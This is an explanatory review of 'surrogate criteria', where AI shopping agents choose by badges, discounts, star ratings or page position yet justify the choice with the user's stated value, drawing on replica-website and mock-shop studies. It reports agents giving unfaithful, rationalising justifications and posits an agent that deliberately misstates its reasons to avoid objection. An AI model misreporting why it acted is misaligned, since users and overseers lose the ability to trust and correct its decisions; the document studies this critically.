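# Surrogate criteria in AI agent justifications: when a stated value is replaced by an easily checked proxy

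## What is a surrogate criterion?

A surrogate criterion is an easily checked feature, such as a badge, a star rating or a discount, that an AI agent uses to make a decision instead of the value its user asked it to honour. The agent still explains the decision in terms of that value. For example, an agent shopping for "sustainable" shoes might pick a pair because it has a green leaf badge on the search page, then report that it chose the pair for its sustainability. Researchers have no settled name for this pattern, so "surrogate criterion" is used here as a descriptive label. Related terms include proxies, shortcuts, value-action gaps, unverbalised biases and unfaithful explanations, but none of them covers exactly the same subject.

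The substitution matters because someone who delegates a purchase or a shortlist often sees only the result and the agent's explanation. If the agent cites the stated value regardless of how it decided, reading the explanation more carefully won't reveal the substitution. The user would need another way to find the criterion in use, meaning the feature or features of the options that the decision depends on.

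### Agents and the reasons they give

The agents discussed here run on large language models, programs trained on very large collections of text to continue a piece of writing. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the design that most web-browsing agents share: a language model that interprets the instructions and the page, a memory or scratchpad, and tools for clicking, typing and scrolling. The software passes the model the user's task and the current page, as page code or a screenshot. The model writes its reasoning and proposes an action, and the software carries out the action and returns the new page. The model then revises its plan, and the loop repeats until the model marks the task complete.

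A model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text it writes before it acts. A justification is the reason the model gives for a decision, before or after making it, so a sentence in the trace can also be a justification.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues also distinguish values from preferences. They define a value as a relatively stable principle about what is desirable, and a preference as a choice among the options in a particular context. Their preferences correspond to something on the screen, so an agent told to choose vegan food can tick the vegan filter. Universalism, a value they take from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, covers the welfare of all people and of nature, and no website has a filter for that. A shopper could honour it by supporting a local business, picking an eco-friendly product or buying something that lasts longer. When the user delegates the shopping, the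 agent has to decide what universalism means for each purchase. A preference leaves much less room for substitution, because the filter is very nearly what the user asked for.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation gives the model's real reasoning. In this situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge acts on it.

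Jacovi and Goldberg also invent a system to show why user satisfaction can't establish whether an explanation is faithful. The system highlights parts of the input as the supposed reasons for each answer, choosing random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. These highlights would help users, since highlighted punctuation would alert them to wrong answers, but none of the highlights reflect how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings measure only plausibility. A person who could see whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

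The problem is worse for explanations that language models write themselves, because these models are good at producing fluent reasons. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) counts an explanation as plausible when it is consistent with human reasoning and understanding, and warns that users may rely on such explanations even when they are wrong. Faithfulness is harder to judge. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat it as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and a critic can always find some input where it fails. A later thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers can't observe the decision process directly and so rely on proxies of their own, whose results can vary across tasks and models.

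### The supplier with the badge

Suppose a clothing retailer asks an agent to pick a supplier of cotton shirts that treats its workers fairly. Two suppliers can fill the order at the same price. Supplier A's listing carries a "Fair Work Certified" badge (an invented scheme), and Supplier B's doesn't. Each listing also links to a labour record with audit findings, wages and workers' complaints. Supplier A's latest audit found unpaid overtime, it pays the legal minimum wage, and several complaints against it are unresolved. Supplier B has a clean audit, pays higher wages, and has settled the only complaint against it. The badge is on the first page the agent loads, while the record takes several clicks and some reading. The agent orders from Supplier A and writes, "I chose Supplier A because it treats its workers fairly."

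That one choice doesn't establish what the agent decided by. It may have taken the first listing on the page, or opened the record and misread it. To call the badge a surrogate criterion is to make a claim about what the agent would do across altered versions of the task, and the claim has three parts:

1. The choice follows the badge when the labour record stays fixed. Move the badge from A to B, change nothing else, and the order moves with it.
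2. The choice hardly follows the labour record when the badge stays fixed. Give A a spotless record or a dreadful one, and A wins about as often.
3. The justification names fairness.

Agents don't always choose the same way twice, so the first two conditions are about frequencies. Write P(b, r) for the share of runs in which the agent picks Supplier A when supplier b holds the badge and A has labour record r. The first condition requires P(A, r) − P(B, r) to be large for a given record. The second requires P(b, good) − P(b, bad) to be close to zero for a given badge holder. Neither condition has a natural cut-off. An agent that gives some weight to both features has partly replaced the value, so reporting the two differences is more useful than debating whether the term applies.

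In a swap test, the tester makes these comparisons by changing one feature of the input, holding the rest fixed, and observing both the decision and the justification. If nobody can rerun the agent, an investigator can fit a statistical model to many of its past choices and estimate which attribute counted most in a given choice. That attribute is the revealed driver. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) compares attributes inferred this way with the ones that language models themselves name.

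The second condition excludes reasonable uses of a proxy. A sensible buyer might use the badge to choose between two suppliers with similar labour records. She would meet the first condition but not the second, because a bad audit would change her mind. The third condition concerns whether the agent reports its reasons faithfully. Had the agent written "I chose the certified supplier and did not open the audits", the retailer would have had poor service but an accurate account of it, and could have sent the agent back to read the audits. Verbalising a feature means citing it as a reason for the decision. An agent that copies out the whole listing mentions the badge and the postcode without citing either as a reason.

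Gebreegziabher and colleagues found agents doing something very close to this on replica shopping and travel sites, and call it "rationalization": the agent uses the language of the value, but its action follows a generic cue, as when it clicks on discounts after being told to honour universalism. A justification is a post-hoc rationalisation if other grounds had already fixed the decision and the text merely supports it, even if the text comes before the click in the agent's log. The word still suggests a story told afterwards, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) traces the notion of plausibility to the stories people tell after the fact to justify what they did.

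### Four cases that look similar

An agent that uses the badge as a legitimate proxy can still favor the same badge holders. Suppose the retailer has four hundred possible suppliers. The agent uses the badge to cut the list to thirty, notes that it did so, and checks the records of those thirty. It finds the unpaid overtime at Supplier A and drops A. It never checks Supplier B, which has no badge. The retailer may well object to that, and it can do so because the agent recorded how it made the cut. The agent treated the badge as evidence of fair treatment and stopped relying on it once it had better evidence.

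In another version, the agent decides that fair treatment means good pay, compares wages, and orders from the supplier that pays most without looking at the complaints. The retailer might wish it had also considered overtime, but "fairly" was vague, any sensible account of fair treatment includes pay, and the agent's choice would change if the wages changed enough to alter which supplier pays most. Gebreegziabher and colleagues chose values that can be validly interpreted in several ways, so an agent can disappoint its user without having replaced the value with a proxy.

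The second condition rules out the defence that the agent in the original story merely read "fair treatment" narrowly, as "holds a recognised certificate". Pay is part of how workers fare, while a certificate is a third party's claim that the supplier meets some standard. An agent that understood fairness as meeting that standard would have to care about an audit that found the supplier breaking it.

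An honest mistake can produce the same order and the same justification. The agent opens A's labour record, mistakes an audit from several years ago for the latest one, and concludes that A treats its workers well. The justification is just as wrong about A, but the agent based its choice on the labour record as it read it. If someone points out the audit's date, the agent orders from B instead, and moving the badge doesn't affect its choice.

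Deception is the hardest of the four to tell apart. Suppose the agent reads the labour record correctly and notes in its trace that A treats its workers badly. It orders from A anyway, because a badge holder needs less paperwork, and writes "fair treatment" so that the retailer won't object. This agent meets all three conditions, but so does one that never registered the audit and has merely learned to pair badges with talk of fairness. An agent is deceptive only if it has the truth available and produces the justification in order to mislead, which choices and justifications alone can't establish. The result for the retailer is much the same either way. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) notes that an unfaithful but plausible explanation may deceive a user about the model's rationale, and that poor design is enough to cause this.

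### Every value needs some indicator

A sceptic could reply that this argument wrongly assumes fairness can be checked directly. An audit is an inspector's written account of a visit. Wage figures come from the supplier's own payroll, and the number of complaints depends on whether workers dare to complain. The labour record is therefore a set of proxies, and the badge is another, perhaps summarising an earlier audit. On this view, the agent differs from a careful buyer only in how many proxies it read.

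Researchers use surrogate criteria too. To judge whether an agent had honoured frugality, Gebreegziabher and colleagues looked for choices such as picking the lowest-priced item or using a discount filter. For universalism on a flight-booking site, they looked for a shorter, lower-emission flight. They also had an intermediate grade, "partial", for actions that approximate the value through a weak or indirect proxy. Their use of proxies is unobjectionable because they published the coding rule, so a critic who thinks a discount filter has little to do with frugality can object and recode the data.

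So any complaint has to be about how the agent used the proxy, rather than the fact that it used one. The agent may have failed to disclose the proxy, chosen an invalid one, or kept using it after better evidence contradicted it.

A criterion can be a surrogate even if the agent discloses it or it is usually accurate. Suppose the agent writes "I chose Supplier A because it is certified, and certified suppliers treat their workers fairly", and would have written the same whatever the audit in the file showed. The agent has disclosed that it relies on certification, but it still ignores the labour record. Certification is still a surrogate by the three conditions, though a milder one, since the retailer can see the weak step and ask about it. Or suppose the certifier is excellent and certified suppliers nearly always treat their workers well. An agent that silently relies on certification will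 then do fine on most orders, and its justifications will mostly be true of the supplier. They will be true by luck, in the sense that nothing in the agent's procedure would catch an exception.

To be valid, a proxy also needs more than a correlation with the stated value. Large firms may be more likely both to hold certificates and to pay well, in which case choosing by certificate mostly selects large firms. The certificate should still predict fair treatment among the suppliers on offer, given whatever else the agent could find out about them. If the agent could easily find a damning audit, the certificate probably adds very little.

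"Better evidence" must also be available to the agent. If the labour records require a login the agent doesn't have, relying on the badge may be the best it can do, and the honest justification is that A is certified and the agent couldn't check further. An agent that could have opened the records but didn't has no such excuse, because not looking is one way a substitution happens.

### Older versions of the idea

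Surrogate criteria have a human counterpart in attribute substitution, which Kahneman and Frederick introduced in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002). It occurs when a person sets out to assess one attribute of an object (the target attribute) but instead assesses another that comes to mind more readily. Kahneman's *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2003) illustrates this with a survey that asked students how happy they were with life in general and how many dates they had had in the past month. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first. In Kahneman's interpretation, the dating question evoked a feeling about their romantic life, and the students reported that feeling as their happiness without noticing the switch.

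An older experiment by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Kahneman retells, is closer in design to the supplier case. They described a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., as orderly, a dull writer and given to corny puns, so that he would resemble students in the smaller fields. One group of participants estimated the relative size of nine fields. Another ranked the fields by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A third group, graduate students in psychology, learned that the sketch was based on tests of dubious validity, then ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. With such poor evidence, they should have relied on the sizes of the fields, but their likelihood rankings correlated at 0.98 with the resemblance rankings and at −0.63 with the estimated sizes. The experiment is informative because resemblance and field size pointed in opposite directions,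 much as the badge and the labour record do for Suppliers A and B. If the sketch had fitted a student in a large field, nobody could have told which attribute the participants were using.

The participants also labelled their answers "likelihood", so their output was named after the target attribute, as the agent's is. But they only had to rank the fields, and the result doesn't depend on any reasons they gave, so the third condition has no real counterpart. The mechanism may differ too. Kahneman's account depends on what comes effortlessly to a human mind, and a badge may not be "easy" for a language model in that sense. For an agent, "easier to check" can simply mean something like fewer clicks and less text.

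In management accounting, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) described a similar substitution in *Lost in Translation*. They used the name surrogation for managers acting as though a performance measure were the strategic goal that it only represents. For example, a manager whose job is to raise customer satisfaction comes to treat the survey score as satisfaction itself. The researchers derived their predictions from attribute substitution and found support for them in two experiments. Surrogation was most common when the company paid managers on a single measure of the goal and less common when it paid them on several. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), the same researchers found that managers who had chosen the strategy themselves surrogated less, while deliberating about it without choosing it made no detectable difference.

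*Surrogation*, an experimental study of measurement and cognitive effort, found that the presence of a measure was enough to cause surrogation, even when managers' pay didn't depend on it. The study also supports the theory that surrogating takes a manager less thought than not surrogating. An AI agent likewise gets no bonus for choosing badge holders, but its proxies can have different origins. Someone in the company chose the survey score to stand for satisfaction, and a certifier meant a labour certificate to stand for fair treatment. An agent can also decide by a discount label or a "bestseller" star, which was never meant to represent anybody's values.

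In medicine, "surrogate" is a neutral term. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of a direct measure of how a patient feels, functions or survives, such as cholesterol in place of deaths from heart disease. Trials use surrogates because the real outcome can take years to appear or happen to very few participants. Manyara and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, report that between 17% and 78% of trials use one as a primary outcome, depending on the field and the definition. They wrote their guideline after calls for trial teams to state explicitly that they are using a surrogate, explain why, and consider its limitations.

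Medicine also requires a surrogate endpoint to be valid, which means that a treatment's effect on the endpoint has to predict its effect on the real outcome. Correlation between the endpoint and the outcome isn't enough. Even then, approval can turn out to be a mistake. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the cancer drug bevacizumab for breast cancer based on progression-free survival, the time before the disease gets worse, and later revoked that approval. A well-reported surrogate endpoint is still much closer to a legitimate proxy than to a surrogate criterion. The trial team names it in the protocol before the first patient enrols, whereas the agent in the supplier example gives the retailer a sentence about fairness after placing the order.

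## What do agents do when they are told to act on a value?

Gebreegziabher and colleagues told web-browsing agents to shop, book travel and look for housing on behalf of a user with a stated value, and logged each reasoning step and click. Naming a value changed what the agents did, but in many runs the agent wrote about the value and then settled for an option with a discount or a high rating. The evidence that the prompts affected what the agents did is stronger than the evidence that discounts and ratings did, because the researchers kept the task the same when they varied the prompt, but they never moved a discount from one product to another.

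### Running errands for Sarah

The researchers built six replica websites, modelled on Amazon, Google Flights, Yelp, Avis, Airbnb and Zillow, and filled them with content from the originals. Replicas don't block automated visitors, and their advertisements stay the same between runs. The 14 tasks were ordinary errands, such as buying milk, headphones or shoes, booking a flight from Chicago to Los Angeles, picking a coffee shop to work from, or renting a car for a weekend. In six of the tasks, some search results carried red discount labels, gold bestseller stars or similar badges.

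Each prompt described "Sarah", a 30-year-old who values one particular thing, and defined that thing. Six of the things she could value were classed as values: universalism, frugality, convenience, conformity, tradition and innovation. The other six were classed as preferences: cost savings, veganism, luxury, health consciousness, self-service and support for local businesses. In a baseline condition, the prompt contained only the task.

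Three of the four agents were language models (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1) that controlled a browser through the open-source library Browser-use. The fourth was OpenAI's Operator, a ready-made web agent. Every run started with a fresh browser session. The researchers discarded runs that never reached the final page, which left 427 traces, about 76% of the total. Of these, 220 were with a value, 152 with a preference and 55 with neither.

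They then sorted the agents' reasoning into three kinds. In interpretive reasoning, the agent connects the value to something it can find on the page. One DeepSeek agent wrote that Sarah values tradition, so it would look for family-owned or long-established cafés, and then scanned the descriptions for signs of ownership. In procedural reasoning, the agent uses the page's controls almost immediately, as when GPT-4o searched for "discount headphones" and applied a price filter. In rationalisation, the agent talks about the value but then makes a generic choice. Value prompts mostly produced interpretive reasoning, while preference prompts produced more procedural reasoning.

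The researchers also graded whether the agent's actions matched its reasoning. A run was "aligned" if the agent acted on the value it had named, "partial" if it used a weak or indirect proxy, and "misaligned" if it contradicted or ignored the value. Three researchers reviewed different parts of the data, so the grades can't show whether two people would have judged the same run alike.

### The prompts did change behaviour

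Agents often took a default option, usually the first one on the screen, when the prompt didn't include a value. They more often chose options with at least some connection to a value when the prompt included one, such as organic products for universalism, discounted products for frugality and family-owned businesses for tradition. Value prompts also led agents to scroll further and compare more items. In one flight booking, GPT-4o filtered for shorter flights, looked at the connections and compared alternatives before choosing.

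The researchers also measured the effect on the agents' paths. They split each run into pairs of consecutive actions, such as a search followed by a filter, and calculated how similar any two runs were, with 0 meaning no shared pairs. Runs with the same value or preference averaged 0.17, against 0.08 for runs with different ones. The difference is real, but both averages are low, and the tasks may explain some of it. The researchers ran each task only under the conditions that applied to it, so two runs with the same preference may also have been more likely to share a task.

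Still, an agent wouldn't start looking for family-owned cafés if it ignored value prompts altogether, so the problems in the other runs must have another cause.

### Stars for tradition, discounts for frugality

The clearest failures came in runs where the agent named a sensible way to honour the value and then did something else. Some agents told to act on tradition said they would look for family-owned or long-established cafés, but then searched for coffee shops, filtered for ratings above four stars and selected the first result. Another agent tried to connect the two, writing in its log that higher ratings or certain price ranges might indicate a traditional setting. Star ratings record how much customers liked a place, so these steps could have selected a café that opened last month. Agents with no value in their prompts also tended to choose by ratings, so in these runs the tradition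 prompt seems to have changed what the agents wrote more than how they chose.

Agents buying headphones for Sarah, who is frugal, consistently chose the first item with a discount badge, even when comparable headphones without a badge cost less. They described the purchase as frugal. One agent called a pair marked down from $107.99 to $89.99 good value for money. But the seller sets both prices, and even a heavily discounted product can be expensive. This is the most informative of the cases because choosing by badge and choosing by lowest price led to different headphones, much as resemblance and field size led to different answers in the Tom W. experiment. It isn't conclusive, since headphones differ in quality and the researchers judged which ones were comparable.

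On sustainability, some agents wrote about the environment and then chose an item with a higher discount. Their only steps were to load the page, see the discount, add the item to the cart and finish. It is hard to see how a discount could be evidence of sustainability. Sustainability isn't one of the study's 12 values and preferences, so these were presumably universalism runs, since the prompt's definition of universalism includes protecting nature.

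### What agents favoured when nobody named a value

In the baseline runs, agents tended to buy cheap or well-rated products and justified their choices with phrases like "this seems affordable". Gebreegziabher and colleagues describe these tendencies as implicit values of frugality and conformity. For milk, the average choice was at about the 28th price percentile, and every choice was among the cheapest 40% of options. For headphones, the average was the 9th percentile. The pattern was weaker for shoes, where agents paid an average of $44.26 and the average price of suitable pairs was $50.09.

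These figures rest on very few purchases, with 55 baseline runs spread over 14 tasks, or about four per task. The websites may also have contributed to the result. A small recommender system running on GPT-4o-mini reordered the search results, with instructions to consider price and value along with relevance and quality. If it moved cheaper items up the page, an agent that simply took one of the first results would look frugal.

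The agents' baseline preference for cheap products also makes the frugality runs harder to interpret. An agent told to be frugal that buys cheap milk may be following its instructions, or doing what it would have done anyway. The same problem arises for conformity, which the researchers identified by choices of popular and highly rated products. Tradition and universalism are better tests, because the agents' default choices don't already resemble them.

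### Shorter runs on pages with badges

Agents took fewer steps on tasks with promotional badges, where a step is one cycle of reasoning and action. The averages were:

| Agent | Value prompt, no badges | Value prompt, badges | Preference prompt, no badges | Preference prompt, badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.86 | 2.60 | 5.08 | 2.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.36 | 3.14 | 5.45 | 3.25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.36 | 3.40 | 4.55 | 2.67 |
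| Operator | 4.62 | 3.83 | 4.86 | 3.50 |

Operator's differences were smaller and not statistically significant. For the other three, the pattern fits an agent that stops looking once it sees something it can justify. *CAVEAT* (2026), a later test of shopping agents, calls this failure premature search closure.

The comparison has a serious weakness. The badges always appeared on the same six tasks, so the columns with and without badges seem to compare different tasks. Buying something on the Amazon replica took fewer steps than renting a car, regardless of badges. The researchers still found a reduction in steps when they used a regression to control for task type, which helps, but two tasks of the same type can differ in length. Running the same task with and without badges would have shown whether the badges caused the reduction.

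The effect sizes are also unreliable. The researchers report a standardised difference of −2.21 for GPT-4o with value prompts, but their means and standard deviations (0.9 and 0.7 steps) imply a value closer to −4. The gap between the averages is large either way, so the error is mainly a reason to check their other statistics.

One of these concerns the link between longer runs and better alignment. Aligned runs took 1.77 more steps on average than misaligned ones, while partially aligned runs didn't differ significantly from either. The researchers report F(2,424) = 6.53 and an effect size, η², of 0.13, which would mean that the alignment grade accounts for 13% of the variation in step count. For a one-way comparison like this one, η² follows directly from the other numbers:

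η² = (2 × 6.53) / (2 × 6.53 + 424) ≈ 0.03

So the grade accounts for about 3% of the variation. The researchers call the effect medium to large, but at 0.03 it is small.

It is also a correlation, as they acknowledge, and it has several possible explanations. More searching may help an agent find a suitable product. Some errands may be both longer and easier to do in keeping with a value. The grading could also create part of the link, because applying a discount filter adds a step and, for frugality, earns the run a better grade. The correlation therefore does not show that forcing an agent to take more steps would improve its choices.

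### Were these really substitutions?

The main difficulty is that the researchers inferred the agents' criteria from reading traces. If an agent notices a discount and then buys the discounted item, that suggests the discount mattered. But the agent could also have taken the first acceptable item on the page and mentioned the discount because it was there. Moving the discount badge to another item would distinguish these explanations, and this test should be fairly easy to run because the researchers' replica sites are open source.

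The agents' instructions also shaped their justifications. The prompt told the agent to report, when relevant, how it was thinking about the user's value, and added, "Only refer to the mentioned value and do not make up new values." An agent that picked headphones for their popularity was therefore told to talk about frugality and had a reason not to mention popularity, so it is unsurprising that the justifications named the value. The choice of a discounted pair over a cheaper one still needs explaining, but we can't tell from the study how often agents would mention a value in ordinary use without being told to.

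Gebreegziabher and colleagues accept longer-lasting goods as a valid expression of universalism, but they later describe agents that used a brand's durability as a proxy for universalism in their reasoning. A grader could therefore judge that an agent buying durable shoes was acting on the value or only on a proxy for it, depending on which passage the grader had in mind.

The researchers' rule for frugality allows a discount filter, yet they present the purchase of discounted headphones as a rationalisation. A discount filter is a reasonable place to start and becomes a problem only when cheaper items are in view. That could justify treating the two cases differently, but the rule as they describe it doesn't include this distinction. Some runs graded "aligned" may therefore contain the same substitution as the headphone runs, in which case the study undercounts it.

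I would put more weight on the headphone and café cases than on any of the totals.

### Professed values and chosen actions

An agent that filters cafés by stars may not know what a traditional café looks like on a review site, or it may know and not act on it. Experiments without a website help to separate these possibilities. For *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write possible actions for each, with every action expressing one of Schwartz's ten basic values. They turned these into four-option multiple-choice questions and asked four models to select the action that best fitted a named value. The models were right 88.7% of the time on average, while two human experts averaged 91.3% on a sample of 50 questions.

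The researchers then asked the same models to answer as a person who strongly holds the value, which is closer to shopping for Sarah. Accuracy fell slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, 3.9% on average and 6.6% for achievement. Not knowing what a value implies therefore seems a poor explanation for the café runs, at least when the options come as short descriptions. Web pages are harder because product listings don't include an explanation of which value they serve.

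In another part of the study, ten models filled in a standard questionnaire about their values and then chose actions without being assigned a value. The priorities in their questionnaire answers and in their choices correlated at only 0.32. The correlation for 47 human participants was 0.41, so the gap isn't unique to language models. Some of it may come from how the values were measured, since rating a value on a questionnaire differs from choosing it over three others. Any single correlation is also rough because each profile contains only ten values.

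Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested seven models on 56 values in 132 scenarios, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as health in Nigeria. Each model stated how far it agreed with a value in that setting and, separately, chose between two written actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. The researchers used F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1, to score how well the choices matched the statements. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.564, and GPT-3.5-turbo lowest, at 0.179.

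Those scores make the gap look wider than it was. F1, as they used it, counts as agreement only the cases where the model rejected a value in both tasks, not those where it accepted the value in both. Since 70–80% of responses were acceptances, the score leaves out most of the consistent behaviour. The raw counts show a mismatch in 14% to 19% of cases, depending on the model.

The mismatches relevant to surrogate criteria are those where the model agreed with a value and then chose the action that went against it. Claude Sonnet 4 did this in 903 of 7,392 cases, about 12%. GPT-3.5-turbo, despite its poor score, did it in only 36. In nearly all of its mismatches, it disagreed with a value and then chose the action that expressed it.

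Even the relevant cases may not be failures. In one example, a model endorsed loyalty in the setting of religion in the United States, then chose to criticise members of its religious group publicly when it disagreed with them. Many loyal people would do the same. The models in these cases also didn't carry out any actions or face a tempting, easily checked proxy, so the results can show inconsistency but not what replaced the value.

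### Inconsistency without a substitute

Some of the mismatch could be noise. If a model answers the same question differently when asked again, its statements and choices will sometimes conflict even if no proxy has replaced the stated value. *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this inconsistency by asking four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each question ten times. On the values questionnaire, GLM4-9B changed its answer at least once on every question, Llama-3-8B on 77.5% of them and Mistral-7B on none. Choices between two concrete actions were more consistent. Llama-3-8B changed its answer on 29.3% of those questions and GLM4-9B on none.

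A model can give consistent answers without having consistent reasons for them. When Mistral-7B answered the questionnaire items in its own words instead of picking an option, it kept the same stance across ten attempts on only 10% of them. Llama-3-8B was supposed to choose the action that fitted a value, but it consistently favoured the second of two options across many scenarios, which means the position of the answer partly influenced its choice. This is closer to a surrogate criterion than anything in the questionnaire results, because position has no bearing on the value.

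Du and colleagues also found that most of the models chose actions that matched the value they preferred. The prompt explains much of the apparent conflict with the value-action gap, because it asked the model to name the more important value and then, in the same answer, to choose an action based on it. Shen and colleagues collected statements and choices separately. They also averaged over eight wordings of each question and found under 5% variation when they repeated prompts on a subset, so random changes in answers probably account for less of the mismatch in their larger models.

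### Evidence from newer models

The four shopping agents date from 2024 and 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The newer studies test related questions but don't repeat the badge comparison. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) covers seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Each model chose between pairs of outcomes, and a ranking fitted to some of its choices predicted the rest correctly 94.4% of the time on average. The study still reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour. Noise in the stated preferences is unlikely to explain this gap, because these preferences are much more orderly than those of the small models above.

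*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the preferences that models express in dedicated tests with their choices in strategic games. Without special instructions, models appeared more concerned about other people and the environment in the tests, while their game choices favoured their own payoff more than expected from the test results. The analysis accounts for the possibility that these choices may reflect poor play rather than different preferences, but it can't fully separate the two.

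Both studies concern preferences that the models already had. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) is more relevant to an assigned value like Sarah's. It gave 1,200 simulated agents value profiles based on the World Values Survey and had another language model judge the values they expressed in conversation. The agents often failed to express their assigned values from the start, but those that did express them tended to keep them. If that holds for shopping agents, reminding an agent of the value halfway through a task may not help much. The experimenters treat their percentages as approximate.

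Agents can also apply an assigned value too rigidly. In a small case study in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026), GPT-4o played an office worker deciding how to spend the evening after an exhausting day. The worker was strongly committed to self-direction, and the level of hedonism varied. GPT-4o chose the gym almost every time, with a probability of 0.93 even at the highest level of hedonism tested. One scenario can't establish a general tendency, but it differs from the headphones example in a useful way. The gym obviously matched the value, so the model didn't need to look for evidence, whereas a shopping page rarely has such an obvious match and usually has several badges that could serve as evidence.

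## Which surface features take over, and why?

Other researchers have moved badges and other cues between products tens of thousands of times, a test the replica-website study didn't include. Agents respond strongly to star ratings, endorsements such as "Overall Pick", and a product's position on the page. By themselves, these experiments don't show that a cue has replaced a stated value, because most of the agents weren't asked to follow a particular value, and none was asked to follow one as hard to check as fairness. It is less certain why agents respond this way, and the evidence for each of the four main explanations has gaps.

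### Eight products on one page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop called ACES that displays eight products in two rows of four. The agent picks one product from a screenshot and can't open product pages, so it has only the information shown there. The researchers asked it for a good product for a typical person and said that the shopper had no particular requirements.

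For each of eight product types, from toothpaste to washing machines, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and attached the tags "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and "Only X Remaining" at random. Tagged products were therefore no better on average than untagged ones, so any difference in sales came from the tag.

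They analysed the choices with a conditional logit model. It gives each product j a score U_j, which adds up contributions from its position, tags, price, rating and reviews, and a constant for the product itself. The probability that the agent picks product j is then

P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ_k exp(U_k)

The "Overall Pick" tag raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 24.3% for Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% for GPT-4.1 and 42.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The "Sponsored" tag lowered a 10% chance slightly, to between 7.9% and 8.9%, and the scarcity tag had little effect or a small negative one. Each tag adds an amount β to the product's score, which multiplies its odds by exp(β). For Claude Sonnet 4, "Overall Pick" had a β of 1.06, so it multiplied the odds by about 2.9.

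Position mattered about as much as the endorsement for two of the three models. All three favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. These preferences can change without warning. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

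The score also gives an exchange rate between a cue and money. If a tag adds β and price enters as β_price × ln(price), a seller with the tag can multiply the price by exp(β / |β_price|) without losing sales. Allouah and colleagues report these possible price increases:

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | roughly 100% | roughly 100% | 17% |
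| "Overall Pick" tag | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | about a third | 67% | about a quarter |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a later audit that also expresses marketing cues as price premiums, warns against reading a premium as the strength of the cue, because a model that is barely sensitive to price will produce a large premium for almost any cue. Low price sensitivity doesn't explain Gemini 2.5 Flash's premium for the endorsement, since it was the most price-sensitive of the three models. The later audit found that agents responded to some cues and not others, and that they strongly favoured whatever came first.

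A shopper with no requirements could reasonably give some weight to an endorsement, and a high position on real sites is often informative too, so the effect of changing the instructions is more revealing. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce its effect. When they were also told to prioritise price, they became much more sensitive to price and the "Overall Pick" badge gave products less of an advantage, but some position bias remained. An instruction can therefore weaken a badge's influence, at least when it concerns something as easy to read as a price.

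### Two products in two tabs

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on a simpler choice in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. The agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put the best product in the cart. Before the agent saw the pages, the researchers' software added a line such as "This product is a best seller!" to one product or the other. The researchers then repeated the experiment with pairs that had equal ratings, and again after making the prices equal too.

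The table shows each feature's effect on a product's chance of selection, in percentage points. "Nudge" is the average effect for ten added lines.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Nudge | Nudge, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
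| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| 30 people | 5.0 | 9.4 | not tested | 9.9 | not tested |

Most of the models seemed to choose by rating if the ratings differed, by price if they didn't, and by the nudge if nothing else separated the products. The size of a difference mattered much less than its direction. Once one product was clearly cheaper, a further price cut had little effect. Some models didn't follow this order at all. GPT-4.1 Nano, for example, chose the product it viewed first almost every time, whatever the ratings and prices.

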